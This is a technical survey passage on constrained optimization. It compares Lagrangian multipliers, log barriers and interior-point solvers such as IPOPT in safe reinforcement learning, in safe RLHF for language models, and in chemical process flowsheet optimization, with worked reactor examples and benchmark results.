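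Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 2,480 training runs on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the tradeoff between return and cost. Then they compared the best fixed multiplier with dual ascent and a PI controller, at two cost limits per task and with 10 seeds each.

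No method was consistently best, and the ranking could change when only the cost limit changed. Dual ascent ended above the limit in four of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while the PI controller and the fixed multiplier each did so in seven. In a navigation task with a limit of 10, dual ascent ended with a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6. The PI controller reached a higher return of 22.3, but its cost was 27.5.

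This is weak evidence against PI control itself, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one pair of gains, both 0.0001, while dual ascent used a step size of 0.035. The integral part of the PI controller therefore moved 350 times more slowly for the same violation. They acknowledge that other gains might perform differently. *LOCU* (2026) varied the PID gains in a method that also reduces conflicts between the gradients of several constraints, and found that sensitivity to the gains remained a problem.

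Results also varied widely between seeds. Even when the average cost met the limit, individual runs could violate it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

### A zero duality gap and the last policy

For any multiplier, the highest value of the reactor's charged objective is an upper bound on the profit that the limit allows:

$$\max_x \; \big[\,10x - x^2 - \lambda (x - 3)\,\big] = \frac{(10 - \lambda)^2}{4} + 3\lambda$$

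The bound is 25 at λ = 0 and reaches its minimum of 21 at λ = 4. Since 21 is also the constrained optimum, the duality gap, the difference between the best bound and the true optimum, is zero. Dual ascent moves the multiplier toward the best bound. (In a minimization problem the bound is a lower one and the method raises it, hence the name.)

Non-convex problems can have a gap between the optimal value and the best bound. In the previous section's example, which minimized cos x with sin x at most 0.5, the optimal value is 0.87 and the best bound is 0.5. Randomizing closes this gap, because choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 otherwise gives an average of 0.5 for both the sine and the cosine. A CMDP allows this kind of randomizing, since it limits only an average cost and its policies may be random. Spoor and colleagues credit Paternain and colleagues with proving in 2019 that constrained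 reinforcement learning has a zero duality gap. The result applies to the full set of policies, and a given neural network can represent only some of them.

A zero gap means that the dual problem has the right optimal value, but the last policy of a run may still violate the limit. In the reactor that may overheat in 10% of runs, let q again be the probability of a load of 5. As with a fixed penalty for each failure, the best policy jumps from q = 1 to q = 0 when λ passes 4. Each overheating policy raises the multiplier by 0.9η, and each cautious one lowers it by 0.1η, so in the long run one policy in ten overheats. The average over the run has the permitted 10% risk and the optimal reward of 21.4, but each individual policy overheats the reactor either always or never, and training may end on one that always does.

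The general guarantee for dual ascent also applies to averages. If the multiplier starts at zero, the violations over K rounds sum to at most the final multiplier divided by η, so their average shrinks toward zero as long as the multiplier stays bounded. A developer could get the same average in use by saving the policy from every round and picking one at random for each run.

An entropy term can make the last policy itself converge. With a temperature of 1, the best q in the example falls smoothly as λ rises and equals 0.1 at λ = 6.2, so dual ascent with small steps can converge to that point.

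Yu, Song and colleagues (*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) combine an entropy term with a smoother multiplier. Without smoothing, the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit. They make the multiplier change continuously by adding the quadratic term λ²/(2β) to the multiplier's objective, along with a term that gives more weight to high-reward trajectories. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the policy's last iterate converges if the policy and the multiplier do not react too strongly to each other.

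The policy it converges to may still violate the limit slightly. If some policy meets the limit with a margin of σ, no policy scores more than Δ above it, and the multiplier's cap is at least Δ/σ, the violation is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta\sigma}$$

For example, with Δ = 9, σ = 1 and β = 100, the bound is 0.09. A larger β tightens the bound but also makes the multiplier react more strongly, which can break the condition for convergence. Yu and colleagues can remove the remaining violation by matching β to the problem, but the formula for that value requires the optimal multiplier, which the method is meant to find.

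## Using barrier functions to stay inside the limits

Primal-dual methods raise the multiplier after a policy has violated a limit, whereas a barrier function acts while the limit still holds. The function grows without bound as the operating point approaches the limit from inside. The optimizer subtracts it from the objective, so the penalty for moving too close always outweighs the gain. A solver with an exact model can stay inside simple limits this way throughout its run, but a learning system needs further precautions because it takes finite steps based on noisy estimates.

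### The log barrier and the central path

The usual barrier uses the logarithm of the distance to each limit. With a barrier parameter μ > 0, the general problem becomes

$$\max_x \; f(x) + \mu \sum_i \log(-g_i(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) = 0$$

For the reactor, the objective is 10x − x² + μ log(3 − x). Let s = 3 − x be the distance to the ceiling. At the optimum, the profit gained by raising the load slightly equals the barrier's push in the other direction:

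$$4 + 2s = \frac{\mu}{s} \quad \Rightarrow \quad s = \sqrt{1 + \mu/2} - 1$$

| μ | Distance s | μ/s | Profit lost | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 4.45 | 0.949 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.0247 | 4.05 | 0.0994 | 166 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 4.00 | 0.00999 | 1,606 |

As μ shrinks, these optima trace a curve called the central path, which leads to the constrained optimum at a load of 3. The ratio μ/s approaches the Lagrange multiplier of 4 because it takes the multiplier's place in the slope condition. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions require the multiplier times the distance s to be zero, but with the barrier this product equals μ. The distance is therefore about μ divided by the multiplier, and the lost profit is about μ. In a convex problem with m limits, the loss is at most mμ.

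*Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem* (Lee, Yang and Park, 2026) uses the same ratio to estimate multipliers in ordinary decision problems solved with a log barrier. Its error bounds also shrink in proportion to μ.

An inactive limit needs no special treatment. If the reactor had a second ceiling at a load of 5, the distance to it would stay near 2, and its estimated multiplier, about μ/2, would go to zero as μ does. The solver therefore never has to work out which combination of limits is active. In the chemical engineering thesis *An Interior Point Algorithm for Large-Scale Nonlinear Optimization*, Wächter (2002) chose a barrier method for this reason. The most popular solvers of the time had to identify the active bounds explicitly, which could take exponentially longer as problems grew.

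### Why the parameter shrinks gradually

Starting with a tiny μ would make the problem hard to solve. The curvature of the reactor's objective at the optimum, shown in the last column of the table, grows roughly as 16/μ. As with a large quadratic penalty, this forces a simple gradient method to take small steps. The largest usable step size falls from 0.09 at μ = 1 to 0.0012 at μ = 0.01. With many variables, the problem becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that the objective curves sharply toward the active limits and gently along them, so no single step size suits both directions.

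Newton's method corrects for this by dividing the slope by the curvature, but the correction works only close to the solution. Suppose the reactor is at the optimum for μ = 0.1, which is 0.0247 below the ceiling, and the solver reduces μ to 0.01. The next Newton step is 0.198 long and takes the load to 3.17, well over the ceiling. Wächter notes that the region where the plain method converges shrinks to nothing as μ approaches zero.

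Primal-dual interior-point methods avoid most of this trouble by treating the multiplier as a separate variable z. They apply Newton's method to the pair of equations

$$4 + 2s = z, \qquad s z = \mu$$

These equations contain no division by s, so they stay well behaved near the limit. From the same starting point, one step reaches a distance of 0.0027, close to the target of 0.0025. These methods solve the equations to update the decision and the multiplier together, whereas those in the previous section alternate between the two updates. *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems* (2024) reports that the primal-dual version also converges significantly better when function values are noisy.

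A step can still be too long, so these solvers also use the fraction-to-the-boundary rule. If τ is 0.99, no step may use up more than 99% of the present distance to any bound:

$$s_{\text{new}} \ge (1 - \tau)\, s$$

The primal-dual step above passes this test at full length. The plain Newton step would have to shrink to 12% of its length, which would prevent a crossing but not improve the step's direction. It would leave the reactor only 0.00025 from its ceiling, where the curvature is so high that the plain method would need about six more small steps to get back to a distance of 0.0025.

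### IPOPT and what its intermediate points satisfy

IPOPT, which grew out of Wächter's thesis, is an interior-point solver widely used in process optimization. *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm* (Wächter and Biegler, 2004) gives its default settings. It starts with μ = 0.1 and solves each barrier problem only until the error falls to 10μ, since solving exactly for a temporary μ would be wasted effort. It then reduces μ to 0.2μ or μ^1.5, whichever is smaller. This gives 0.1, 0.02, 0.0028, 0.00015 and 0.0000018, so μ shrinks by much larger factors toward the end. With the default tolerance, μ stops at 10⁻⁹, where the reactor would be less than a billionth of a unit from its ceiling.

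IPOPT solved the largest process problem in the thesis, which had more than 2 million variables and 4,500 free quantities, in under seven hours on a workstation. In the later tests, it solved 895 of 954 standard problems. Programmers are still adapting the algorithm to new machines, as in *Porting the Nonlinear Optimization Library HiOp to Accelerator-Based Hardware Architectures* (2026).

The starting point must be strictly inside the bounds, because the barrier uses the logarithm of each variable's distance to its bound, which is undefined when that distance is zero or negative. If a user starts a variable at 5 when its upper bound is 3, IPOPT moves it to 2.97. The barrier problem has no solution if the model equations force a variable to sit exactly on its bound, so IPOPT first loosens every bound by about one part in 10⁸.

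The name "interior-point method" suggests that every intermediate point of an IPOPT run respects all the limits. In fact, IPOPT keeps only the individual variables within their (slightly loosened) bounds. It rewrites any more general limit, g(x) ≤ 0, with a slack variable:

$$g(x) + s = 0, \qquad s \ge 0$$

The slack stays positive throughout, but the equation joins the model equations, which IPOPT satisfies only at convergence. Suppose the engineer limits the reactor's temperature rise to 60 degrees, and the model equation says that each unit of load adds 20 degrees. If the user starts at a load of 5 and a rise of 100 degrees, IPOPT moves the rise to 59.4 and leaves the load alone. This point is inside the barrier, although a real reactor at that load would exceed its limit by 40 degrees. A full Newton step would remove the error here because the equation is linear, but nonlinear equations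 usually take many steps. (The next section explains how IPOPT decides whether a step has made progress on these errors.)

Keeping variables within their bounds is still useful, because a model can fail outside them. For example, the logarithm of a negative concentration is undefined, and IPOPT never evaluates the equations at such a point.

### A log barrier on a sampled cost

*IPO* (2019), short for Interior-point Policy Optimization, brought the log barrier to deep reinforcement learning. It adds a logarithmic term for each cost limit to PPO's objective and improves the sum by gradient steps. The barrier's parameter t corresponds to 1/μ and stays fixed during training. The paper shows that the loss in return is at most m/t for m limits if the optimal policy is strictly feasible. It suggests using binary search to find a suitable t.

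A policy behind a barrier should end up slightly under its cost limit. In the CSPO benchmark of the previous section, however, IPO finished above the limit of 25 on eight of the nine tasks. These are the final costs that Belouadah and colleagues report for IPO and for C-TRPO, a later method that also uses a barrier:

| Task | IPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 | 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 | 15.9 |
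| HalfCheetah | 23.8 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| Swimmer | 25.6 | 16.5 |
| CarButton | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| PointButton | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 | 24.8 |

IPO's 95% confidence interval includes the limit of 25 on Swimmer and Hopper, but lies entirely above it on the other six tasks. The violations did not always bring more reward. On Hopper, IPO's return was 186, compared with 1,692 for CSPO.

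The benchmark does not isolate the cause, but a policy can get past IPO's barrier in several ways. For example, the barrier depends on the average cost over sampled runs, so a policy with a true cost of 26 looks feasible whenever a batch happens to average 24.

Gradient steps can also jump over the barrier, because it is weak until the policy is very close to the limit. At a load of 2.5 and μ = 0.1, the slope of the reactor's profit is 5, while the barrier's slope is only −0.2. A step size of 0.2 takes the load to 3.46, past the ceiling. There the logarithm is undefined and the formula for its slope changes sign, so a program that used the formula anyway would push the load further out.

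A newly initialized policy may also violate the limit, and Belouadah and colleagues note that IPO must start from a feasible policy. IPOPT can move a variable inside its bound, but nobody knows in advance which network parameters give a feasible policy.

A log barrier also cannot enforce a cost limit of zero when costs are never negative, because no policy has a cost strictly below zero. The designer would have to allow a small positive cost, which for the reactor means a small chance of overheating.

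### Trust regions that tighten near the limit

C-TRPO uses the barrier to restrict the size of each policy update instead of adding it to the objective. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain this earlier method of theirs and propose a simpler successor. Like P3O, C-TRPO keeps each new policy close to the old one, within a neighborhood called a trust region. It measures the distance between policies with an extra term. If b is the current distance to the cost limit and A is the estimated increase in cost, the term is

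$$D_B = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{b - A}{b}$$

Here u is the fraction of the distance to the limit that would remain after the update. The term is 0.19 for an update that covers half the distance, 1.40 for one that covers 90%, and infinite for one that covers it all. Because the term depends only on this fraction, the permitted cost increase shrinks in proportion to the policy's distance from the limit.

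In problems with finitely many states and actions, very small updates of this kind follow a central path along which the barrier keeps weakening. The policy can therefore approach the limit without the permanent loss of reward that IPO's fixed t causes.

The restriction still applies to an estimated cost, and C-TRPO ended above the limit on three of the nine tasks in the table. Its update is also undefined once a policy violates the limit, so C-TRPO then changes the policy only to reduce the cost until the policy is feasible again.

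The successor, Central Path PPO or C3PO, is not a barrier method despite its name. It uses an absolute-value penalty that starts before the limit. With κ as the penalty weight, it subtracts

$$\kappa \max\big(0,\; A - \min(b,\, w b)\big)$$

from the reward estimate, and Milosevic and colleagues set w to 0.05. If the cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the penalty begins once an update would add more than 0.5. At a cost of 24, it begins at 0.05. If every update used its full allowance, the policy would need about 45 updates to go from a distance of 10 to a distance of 1. When the policy already violates the limit, the penalty is the same as P3O's.

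Milosevic and colleagues argue that approaching the limit slowly also improves the final reward, because a policy that reaches the limit early may settle at a poor local optimum there. Their results on eight tasks give this some support. C3PO did well overall and met the limit of 25 on six tasks, but its final cost was 53.4 on CarButton and 37.9 on PointGoal, compared with 34.0 and 23.3 for C-TRPO. On Humanoid, C3PO was needlessly cautious, earning a reward of 5,389 at a cost of 1.2, while C-TRPO earned 5,746 at a cost of 12.2.

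### Choosing steps that cannot cross

To guarantee safety during training, a method has to bound how far each step can move the policy toward a limit. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) does this for problems where the constraint functions are unknown and only noisy measurements are available. Its example is an engineer who wants to improve a machine's settings without ever exceeding a temperature limit.

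Their method, LB-SGD, takes gradient steps on a log-barrier objective and adapts the step size to the constraint. It relies on a known smoothness constant M, which bounds how quickly the slope of the constraint can change. If the distance to the limit falls at a rate of β in the chosen direction, a step of length r reduces it by at most

$$\beta r + \frac{M}{2} r^2$$

The method can thus choose r so that some distance is sure to remain. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the points the method tries are feasible.

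This safety requires many measurements. For a convex problem with d variables and a target error of ε, the number grows as d²/ε⁶, compared with d²/ε³ for a method with known constraints. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many measurements, rather than 8 times as many. The main alternative, safe Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the measurements and needs only about 1/ε² of them, but that number can grow exponentially with d.

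### Keeping every policy feasible with human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models, where nobody can measure the constraint directly. Its method, ZO-LBPG, must keep every policy it executes feasible, including the slightly altered policies it tries to estimate gradients, because people may see the answers of those policies too.

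The problem is a CMDP with the sign of the costs reversed. Each answer has a hidden helpfulness and a hidden harmlessness for each of m safety rules, and the expected harmlessness V_i must be at least b_i. The distance to limit i is D_i = V_i − b_i. With V_r as expected helpfulness, the policy's parameters θ follow the gradient

$$\nabla V_r + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\nabla V_i}{D_i}$$

The method uses only yes-or-no judgments from evaluators, who compare two answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness and judge whether a single answer meets each safety threshold. Chen and colleagues assume a known relation between hidden scores and these judgments. Under the most common one, the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 1 higher wins 73% of comparisons, so a 73% vote implies a score difference of 1. Inferring scores from votes in this way avoids fitting a separate reward or cost model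 that the policy could learn to exploit.

#### Lower confidence bounds on the distance

The barrier's push is inversely proportional to D_i, so it is most sensitive to errors in the estimated distance near the limit, where the push is most needed. Suppose μ is 0.01 and the true distance is 0.05. The push should be 0.2 times the gradient of harmlessness, but if the estimate is 0.10, it is only 0.1 times the gradient, half of what it should be. If the true distance were 1, the same overestimate of 0.05 would weaken the push by less than 5%.

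ZO-LBPG therefore subtracts a confidence width from each estimated distance and divides by the result. With a width of 0.06, the estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.04 and the push becomes 0.25, slightly stronger than it should be. The width has to be small, or this lower bound would be negative and the formula would fail. The proof requires the width to be at most an eighth of the true distance, about 0.006 in this example. The sampling part of the width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving that part takes four times as many answers.

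#### Coupled rollouts

ZO-LBPG estimates the gradients by shifting the parameters a small distance in a random direction, generating an answer with the shifted policy, and having evaluators compare it with an answer from the current policy. It then divides the difference by the size of the shift, so small shifts greatly amplify random differences between the answers.

Coupled rollouts reduce this noise by generating both answers with the same random seed. The answers are then identical until the policies produce different words, and for a small shift they usually stay identical. Halving the shift quadruples the sampling variance when the answers are independent, but only doubles it when they are coupled.

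Each pair also has its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an update, which gives the right gradient on average over many updates. But a single estimate can point far from the true gradient, so it isn't enough to establish that the next step is safe.

#### The adaptive step

The step size depends on the lower bound for the distance, written D̲_i, and on an upper bound β̄_i for how fast that distance changes along the step. With M as the smoothness constant, the length of the step is at most

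$$\min_i \; \frac{\underline{D}_i}{\sqrt{M \underline{D}_i} + 2 \bar\beta_i}$$

Under this rule, no update can cover more than half the remaining distance to any limit. On the reactor, where M is 0 and β̄ is 1, a load of 2.5 could rise to at most 2.75, instead of 3.46. A second cap keeps the step short enough for the barrier objective to improve.

The shifted policies must also stay inside the limits. The proof shows that the main policy always stays at least a distance cμ from the limits, and ZO-LBPG keeps the shifts small enough to use up at most half of cμ.

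### What the guarantee assumes

With high probability, every executed policy is feasible throughout the run, and the final policy is close to the best feasible one. The safety result depends on several conditions:

- Training starts from a known policy that meets every limit with some room, such as a model already fine-tuned on good answers.
- The relation between hidden scores and judgments is known, and evaluators answer independently according to it.
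- The smoothness constants are known, and the developer controls the random seeds.
- Near the limits, there is always a direction that increases all the small distances at once, at a rate of at least ℓ.

The proof that the final policy is nearly optimal also needs conditions on how well the policy class can represent good behavior.

The constant c in the minimum distance falls exponentially with the number of limits:

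$$c = \frac{3}{2} \left( \frac{\ell}{18\, m L} \right)^m$$

L bounds how fast any distance can change, so ℓ/L is at most 1. Even when ℓ/L is 1, c is 0.083 for one limit and about 0.00001 for three. The guaranteed distance is positive, but with several limits it may be far too small to measure.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, ZO-LBPG needs ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ sampled answers and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments to reach a target error of ε with d parameters. The ε⁻⁸ term comes mostly from estimating the distances, which must be accurate to ε², while the gradients need only be accurate to ε. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading terms do not depend on d, but the leading term for judgments is the larger one only when ε is below 1/d⁵. With 8 parameters and ε = 0.1, the d⁵ε⁻⁷ term is more than 3,000 times larger.

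As in any CMDP, the guarantee also concerns averages, so a feasible policy can still give some harmful answers.

### ZO-LBPG in two experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that learns from the same kind of feedback. Their first test was a small artificial problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 safety limits, in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. The starting policy met the limits with margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. They ran each method for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds, once with 64 simulated evaluators per question and once with 8 evaluators and fewer answers.

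| | ZPGPD-HF | ZO-LBPG |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible policies, low noise | 66.6% | 0% |
| Infeasible policies, high noise | 68.9% | 0% |
| Smallest distance, low noise | −0.118 | +0.052 |
| Smallest distance, high noise | −0.179 | +0.048 |

The distances for ZO-LBPG include the shifted policies. It ended with less reward than ZPGPD-HF, whose policies kept crossing the limits.

The safety of these runs is an empirical result rather than a test of the theorem, because the runs must have used much narrower confidence widths than the theorem requires. With a discount factor of 0.85 and Bradley-Terry evaluators, the sampling part of the theorem's width alone is more than 42, even with the larger batch of 2,048 answers, while no distance in the problem can exceed 3.67.

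The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained an adapter with only 8 parameters for 300 updates, using three random seeds. Two existing models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 256 simulated evaluators per question turned those scores into noisy judgments.

After training for helpfulness alone, the distance to the safety limit was about −0.9. With ZPGPD-HF, 43.5% of policies were infeasible, and the worst had a distance of −0.51. ZO-LBPG had no infeasible policies, and its smallest estimated distance was 0.025. It raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74. ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94 at the end of training, and its feasible policies averaged 2.86.

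The evaluators in both tests followed the assumed relation exactly, which real people would not do. The harmlessness score came from a learned model, and the test could not detect that model's errors. It would also be hard to get enough feedback from people. At these batch sizes, each update uses about 524,000 judgments, so training 8 parameters over 300 updates takes about 157 million judgments.

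## Deciding whether intermediate steps must be feasible

ZO-LBPG keeps every policy it executes within the limits, whereas IPOPT's intermediate points may violate them, which is harmless because they are never executed. Process engineers have had to choose whether intermediate steps must be feasible since they began optimizing whole plants by computer. For them, the choice concerned the model equations first and the limits second, and the usual terms make the two easy to confuse.

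### Two ways to converge a recycle loop

A flowsheet models a plant as units, such as reactors and columns, connected by streams. A sequential modular simulator calculates the units one after another in the direction of flow. A recycle breaks this order because it feeds a stream from a later unit back to an earlier one. The simulator "tears" the loop at one stream, guesses what that stream contains, calculates around the loop, and repeats with the new value until the guess and the result agree.

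A feasible-path optimizer converges this loop at every operating point it tries, so each iterate satisfies the model equations. An infeasible-path optimizer treats the guess as a decision variable and adds an equality constraint that the guess must match the result. This constraint holds only when the optimizer converges.

Infeasible-path methods first worked with simulators that solve all the equations together. Biegler and Hughes (1982), in *Infeasible path optimization with sequential modular simulators*, adapted the methods to the sequential modular simulators that most companies used. The optimization problem had only 10 or 20 variables, and the user only had to replace the simulator's convergence block with an optimization block. Biegler and Hughes showed that the method worked on one simple process, but they did not test it on a difficult flowsheet.

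Equation-oriented software gives the optimizer all the model's variables and equations, while the modular approach hides most equations inside the units (Bongartz and Mitsos, 2017).

### One iteration of each

Both kinds of optimizer commonly use sequential quadratic programming (SQP). At each iterate, SQP replaces the model equations and limits with linear approximations, and the objective with a quadratic approximation. The quadratic also accounts for the curvature of the constraints. SQP solves this simpler problem to find a step, and shortens the step if it would make too little progress.

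A recycle can be added to the reactor example. At a load of x, the reactor leaves 0.1x² of its feed unconverted, and this material returns to the inlet. With a fresh feed of u, the load satisfies

$$x = u + 0.1x^2$$

The profit of 10x − x² is then 10 for each unit converted. The temperature ceiling is still a load of 3, so the best feed is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. Both methods start at a feed of 1.6, where the load is 2.

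On the infeasible path, load and feed are separate variables. Near a load of 2, the feed changes by 0.6 for each unit of load in the linearized equation. SQP raises the load by 1, to the ceiling, and the feed by 0.6, to 2.2. This point violates the true equation by 0.1. The second iteration linearizes again, lowers the feed by 0.1 and reaches the optimum. Each iteration needs one pass around the loop, plus derivatives.

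On the feasible path, the feed is the only variable. The first step is again 0.6, but the simulator must then find the load that a feed of 2.2 really produces, which is 3.27. Plain repeated substitution takes 16 passes to come within 0.001 of that load. The next two iterates have loads of 3.02 and 3.0001.

*A new optimization algorithm with application to nonlinear MPC* (Martinsen, Biegler and Foss, 2004) explains why the first steps agree. An infeasible-path step has one part that reduces the error in the model equations and another that improves the objective. If the equations already hold, the first part is zero, and both methods move in the same direction.

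The name "feasible path" can mislead, because "feasible" refers only to the model equations. In the example, every iterate of the feasible path after the start exceeds the temperature ceiling. The infeasible path's computed load never exceeded 3, but an engineer who stopped it after one iteration and set the feed to 2.2 would still overheat the reactor. The feasible-path run would have predicted the overheating.

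The methods also fail differently. Starting from a load of 0.5, both raise the feed to 2.725 in their first step. This reactor can convert at most 2.5 units, so at that feed the recycle grows without limit and the simulation never converges. A feasible-path optimizer has to detect the failure and try a shorter step. An infeasible-path optimizer passes through this impossible point and reaches the optimum in the next iteration. But its linear approximations can be poor when the errors are large, and if the run fails, its last point may not describe a possible plant.

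Many engineers therefore combine the two. IDAES's *HDA Flowsheet Simulation and Optimization*, a tutorial for an equation-oriented modeling toolkit, initializes the flowsheet sequentially. In *A novel approach for infeasible path optimization of distillation-based flowsheets*, Seidel, Hoffmann and colleagues solve simulation and optimization together but keep the number of optimization variables small, so the engineer needs no specialized solver.

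### Evidence from a reactor and seven distillation processes

Martinsen and colleagues compared the two approaches in MPC with a nonlinear model, where the model equations link each time step to the next. Their feasible-path method, sOPT, simulates the whole horizon at every iterate. Their infeasible-path method, rOPT, solves the model and the optimization together. The simulated reactor has three steady states for the same inputs, and the controller had to hold it at the unstable middle one after a feed concentration rose by 50%. These are the computing times in seconds for the longer horizon, without a nonlinear limit:

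| Time-stepping formula | Variables | sOPT | rOPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 44 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Runge-Kutta (explicit) | 140 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Implicit Euler | 44 | 34 | 5.6 |
| Lobatto (implicit) | 68 | 44 | 7.3 |

An explicit formula gives the next state directly, so simulating at every iterate takes little computation. An implicit formula requires solving equations at every time step, which made sOPT about six times slower than rOPT. sOPT also failed when the horizon had to end exactly at the target state. These results come from one small reactor, but the pattern should hold more widely, since the computation needed for a feasible path depends mainly on how much it takes to solve the model.

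*Improved SQP and SLSQP Algorithms for Feasible Path-based Process Optimisation* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested feasible-path optimization on much larger models. The seven distillation-based processes had between 6,411 and 21,352 variables, but the optimizer handled only the 62 to 187 independent ones. Starting each problem from six random points gave 42 cases. The paper's new algorithm, I-SLSQP, computes each step from a least-squares problem and switches to a quadratic program when rounding errors spoil the result.

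| Solver | Cases with a feasible result |
|---|---|
| I-SLSQP | 42 |
| I-SQP, their improved SQP | 41 |
| SLSQP from the SciPy library | 40 |
| SQP from MATLAB | 13 |
| IPOPT | 6 |

Solvers sometimes stopped at feasible but poor solutions. From one starting point for an acetone-chloroform column, the SciPy solver stopped at an annual cost of about $796,000, while I-SLSQP reached $610,000. I-SQP was faster on the better-conditioned problems but often found worse solutions on the others.

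The low score for IPOPT is little evidence of how the solver performs in its usual role, because here it had no access to most of the simulator's equations and had to approximate the curvature from successive gradients. Ma and colleagues note that interior-point methods may do better when the optimizer has access to the whole model. They also did not test an infeasible-path method, so their results apply to choosing a solver after an engineer has decided on a feasible path.

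### Respecting the limits at every iterate

Some optimizers also keep every iterate within the inequality limits. This is useful in MPC because the controller must act at the end of each sampling period, even if the optimizer has not finished (Kiessling, Vanaret and colleagues, 2024, *An Almost Feasible Sequential Linear Programming Algorithm*). If every iterate is feasible, the controller can use the latest one, although it may not be optimal.

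The simplest way to stay inside a limit is to halve any step that crosses it. In the recycle example, the load then approaches the limit slowly, through 2.55, 2.79 and 2.90, because every full step overshoots. Feasible SQP does better by bending the step. It solves one quadratic program for the ordinary direction and another for a direction tilted into the permitted region, then computes a correction for the curvature of the limits. In the example, the optimizer could measure the overshoot of 0.27 at the trial point and recompute the step with the same slope. This single correction gives a feed of 2.04 and a load of 2.85.

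Martinsen and colleagues built a similar method, rFOPT, which also solves three subproblems per iteration. It reduces the tilt near the solution so that convergence stays fast. However, rFOPT satisfies only the inequality limits at every iterate and meets the model equations at convergence, which is the reverse of a feasible-path method.

| Method | Model equations hold at each iterate | Limits hold at each iterate |
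|---|---|---|
| Infeasible-path SQP | No | No |
| Feasible-path SQP, such as sOPT | Yes | No |
| rFOPT | No | Yes |
| Feasible SQP on a fully simulated model | Yes | Yes |

A controller that may have to stop optimizing early needs the option in the last row of the table. When Martinsen and colleagues stopped sOPT before it converged, the results were satisfactory but included small violations of the limit.

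They write that keeping the limits tripled the computing load. In their timings, rFOPT took 1.3 to 3.3 times as long as rOPT, and about twice as long on average. They found no benefit from keeping the limits in this case, and doing so did not guarantee that the reactor met its limit. The optimizer predicted that the outflow of one component would be exactly at its limit of 5.65, but the measured outflow was about 5.81 because the controller detected the disturbance only through its measurements.

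Kiessling and colleagues describe further drawbacks of requiring feasible intermediate steps. Their earlier method, FSLP, solves linear programs and corrects each step until it is feasible to within 10⁻⁸. These corrections often converge only for small steps. On a test problem with the same structure in every dimension, the largest usable step shrank as the number of variables grew. FSLP also needs a feasible starting point, which is hard to find for a robot that has to move through a maze. *Fast Generation of Feasible Trajectories in Direct Optimal Control* (2024) reports that two other solvers of this kind, FSQP and SEQUOIA, first solve a separate problem to find a feasible starting point.

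The successor, afSLP, accepts points in a narrow "tolerance tube" around the feasible set. On a robot-arm problem, widening the tube from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ reduced the number of constraint evaluations from 723 to 316 and the time from 0.58 to 0.28 seconds. An error of 10⁻⁴ is harmless for many limits, so the wider tube sacrifices little in those cases. An engineer could also tighten the limits by the width of the tube to keep accepted points within the original limits.

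### Filters, restoration and infeasible problems

When iterates may violate constraints, the optimizer needs a way to compare a point with more profit and a larger error to one with less of both. A merit function subtracts a penalty for the error, so someone has to choose its weight. A filter, which IPOPT uses, needs no such weight. It stores pairs of error and profit, and rejects a new point if a stored pair is at least as good in both respects. (In practice the new point must be better by a small margin.)

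The infeasible path above starts with an error of 0 and a profit of 16. Its next point has an error of 0.1 and a profit of 21, which a filter can accept because the profit is higher. If the filter stores that pair, it will reject a later point with an error of 0.2 and a profit of 20.

When no step length gives an acceptable point, the solver enters a restoration phase and reduces the violation without regard to profit until it can resume optimizing. Kiessling and colleagues also use a rule from filter methods that counts a step as progress on the objective only if the predicted gain is large enough relative to the remaining violation. Without this rule, an earlier tolerance-tube method alternated forever between the same two points on one of their examples.

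Restoration may also be needed when the linear approximations of the limits contradict each other, even though the limits themselves do not. Suppose x must satisfy x² ≥ 4 and x ≤ 3, so any value from 2 to 3 is feasible. At x = 0.5, the linear version of the first limit requires x to be at least 4.25, which conflicts with x ≤ 3, so the subproblem has no solution.

Ma and colleagues first relax such a subproblem with a single variable that reduces all the violated requirements by the same fraction. In this example, reducing them by a third gives a step to x = 3, which is feasible. With many constraints, there may be no step that improves them all in proportion, and a solver may wrongly report that the original problem is infeasible. Their algorithm therefore switches to a second relaxation with separate slack variables, which lets some violations fall further than others.

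A truly infeasible problem raises the opposite difficulty, since the solver has to recognize that it should give up. Burke, Curtis and Wang (2014), in *A Sequential Quadratic Optimization Algorithm with Rapid Infeasibility Detection*, report that many solvers either fail or take an excessive number of iterations to do so. Their method solves at most two quadratic programs per iteration:

1. Ignore the objective, and find how far a step can reduce the linearized violation.
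2. Improve the objective, but choose a final step that achieves at least a fixed fraction of that reduction.

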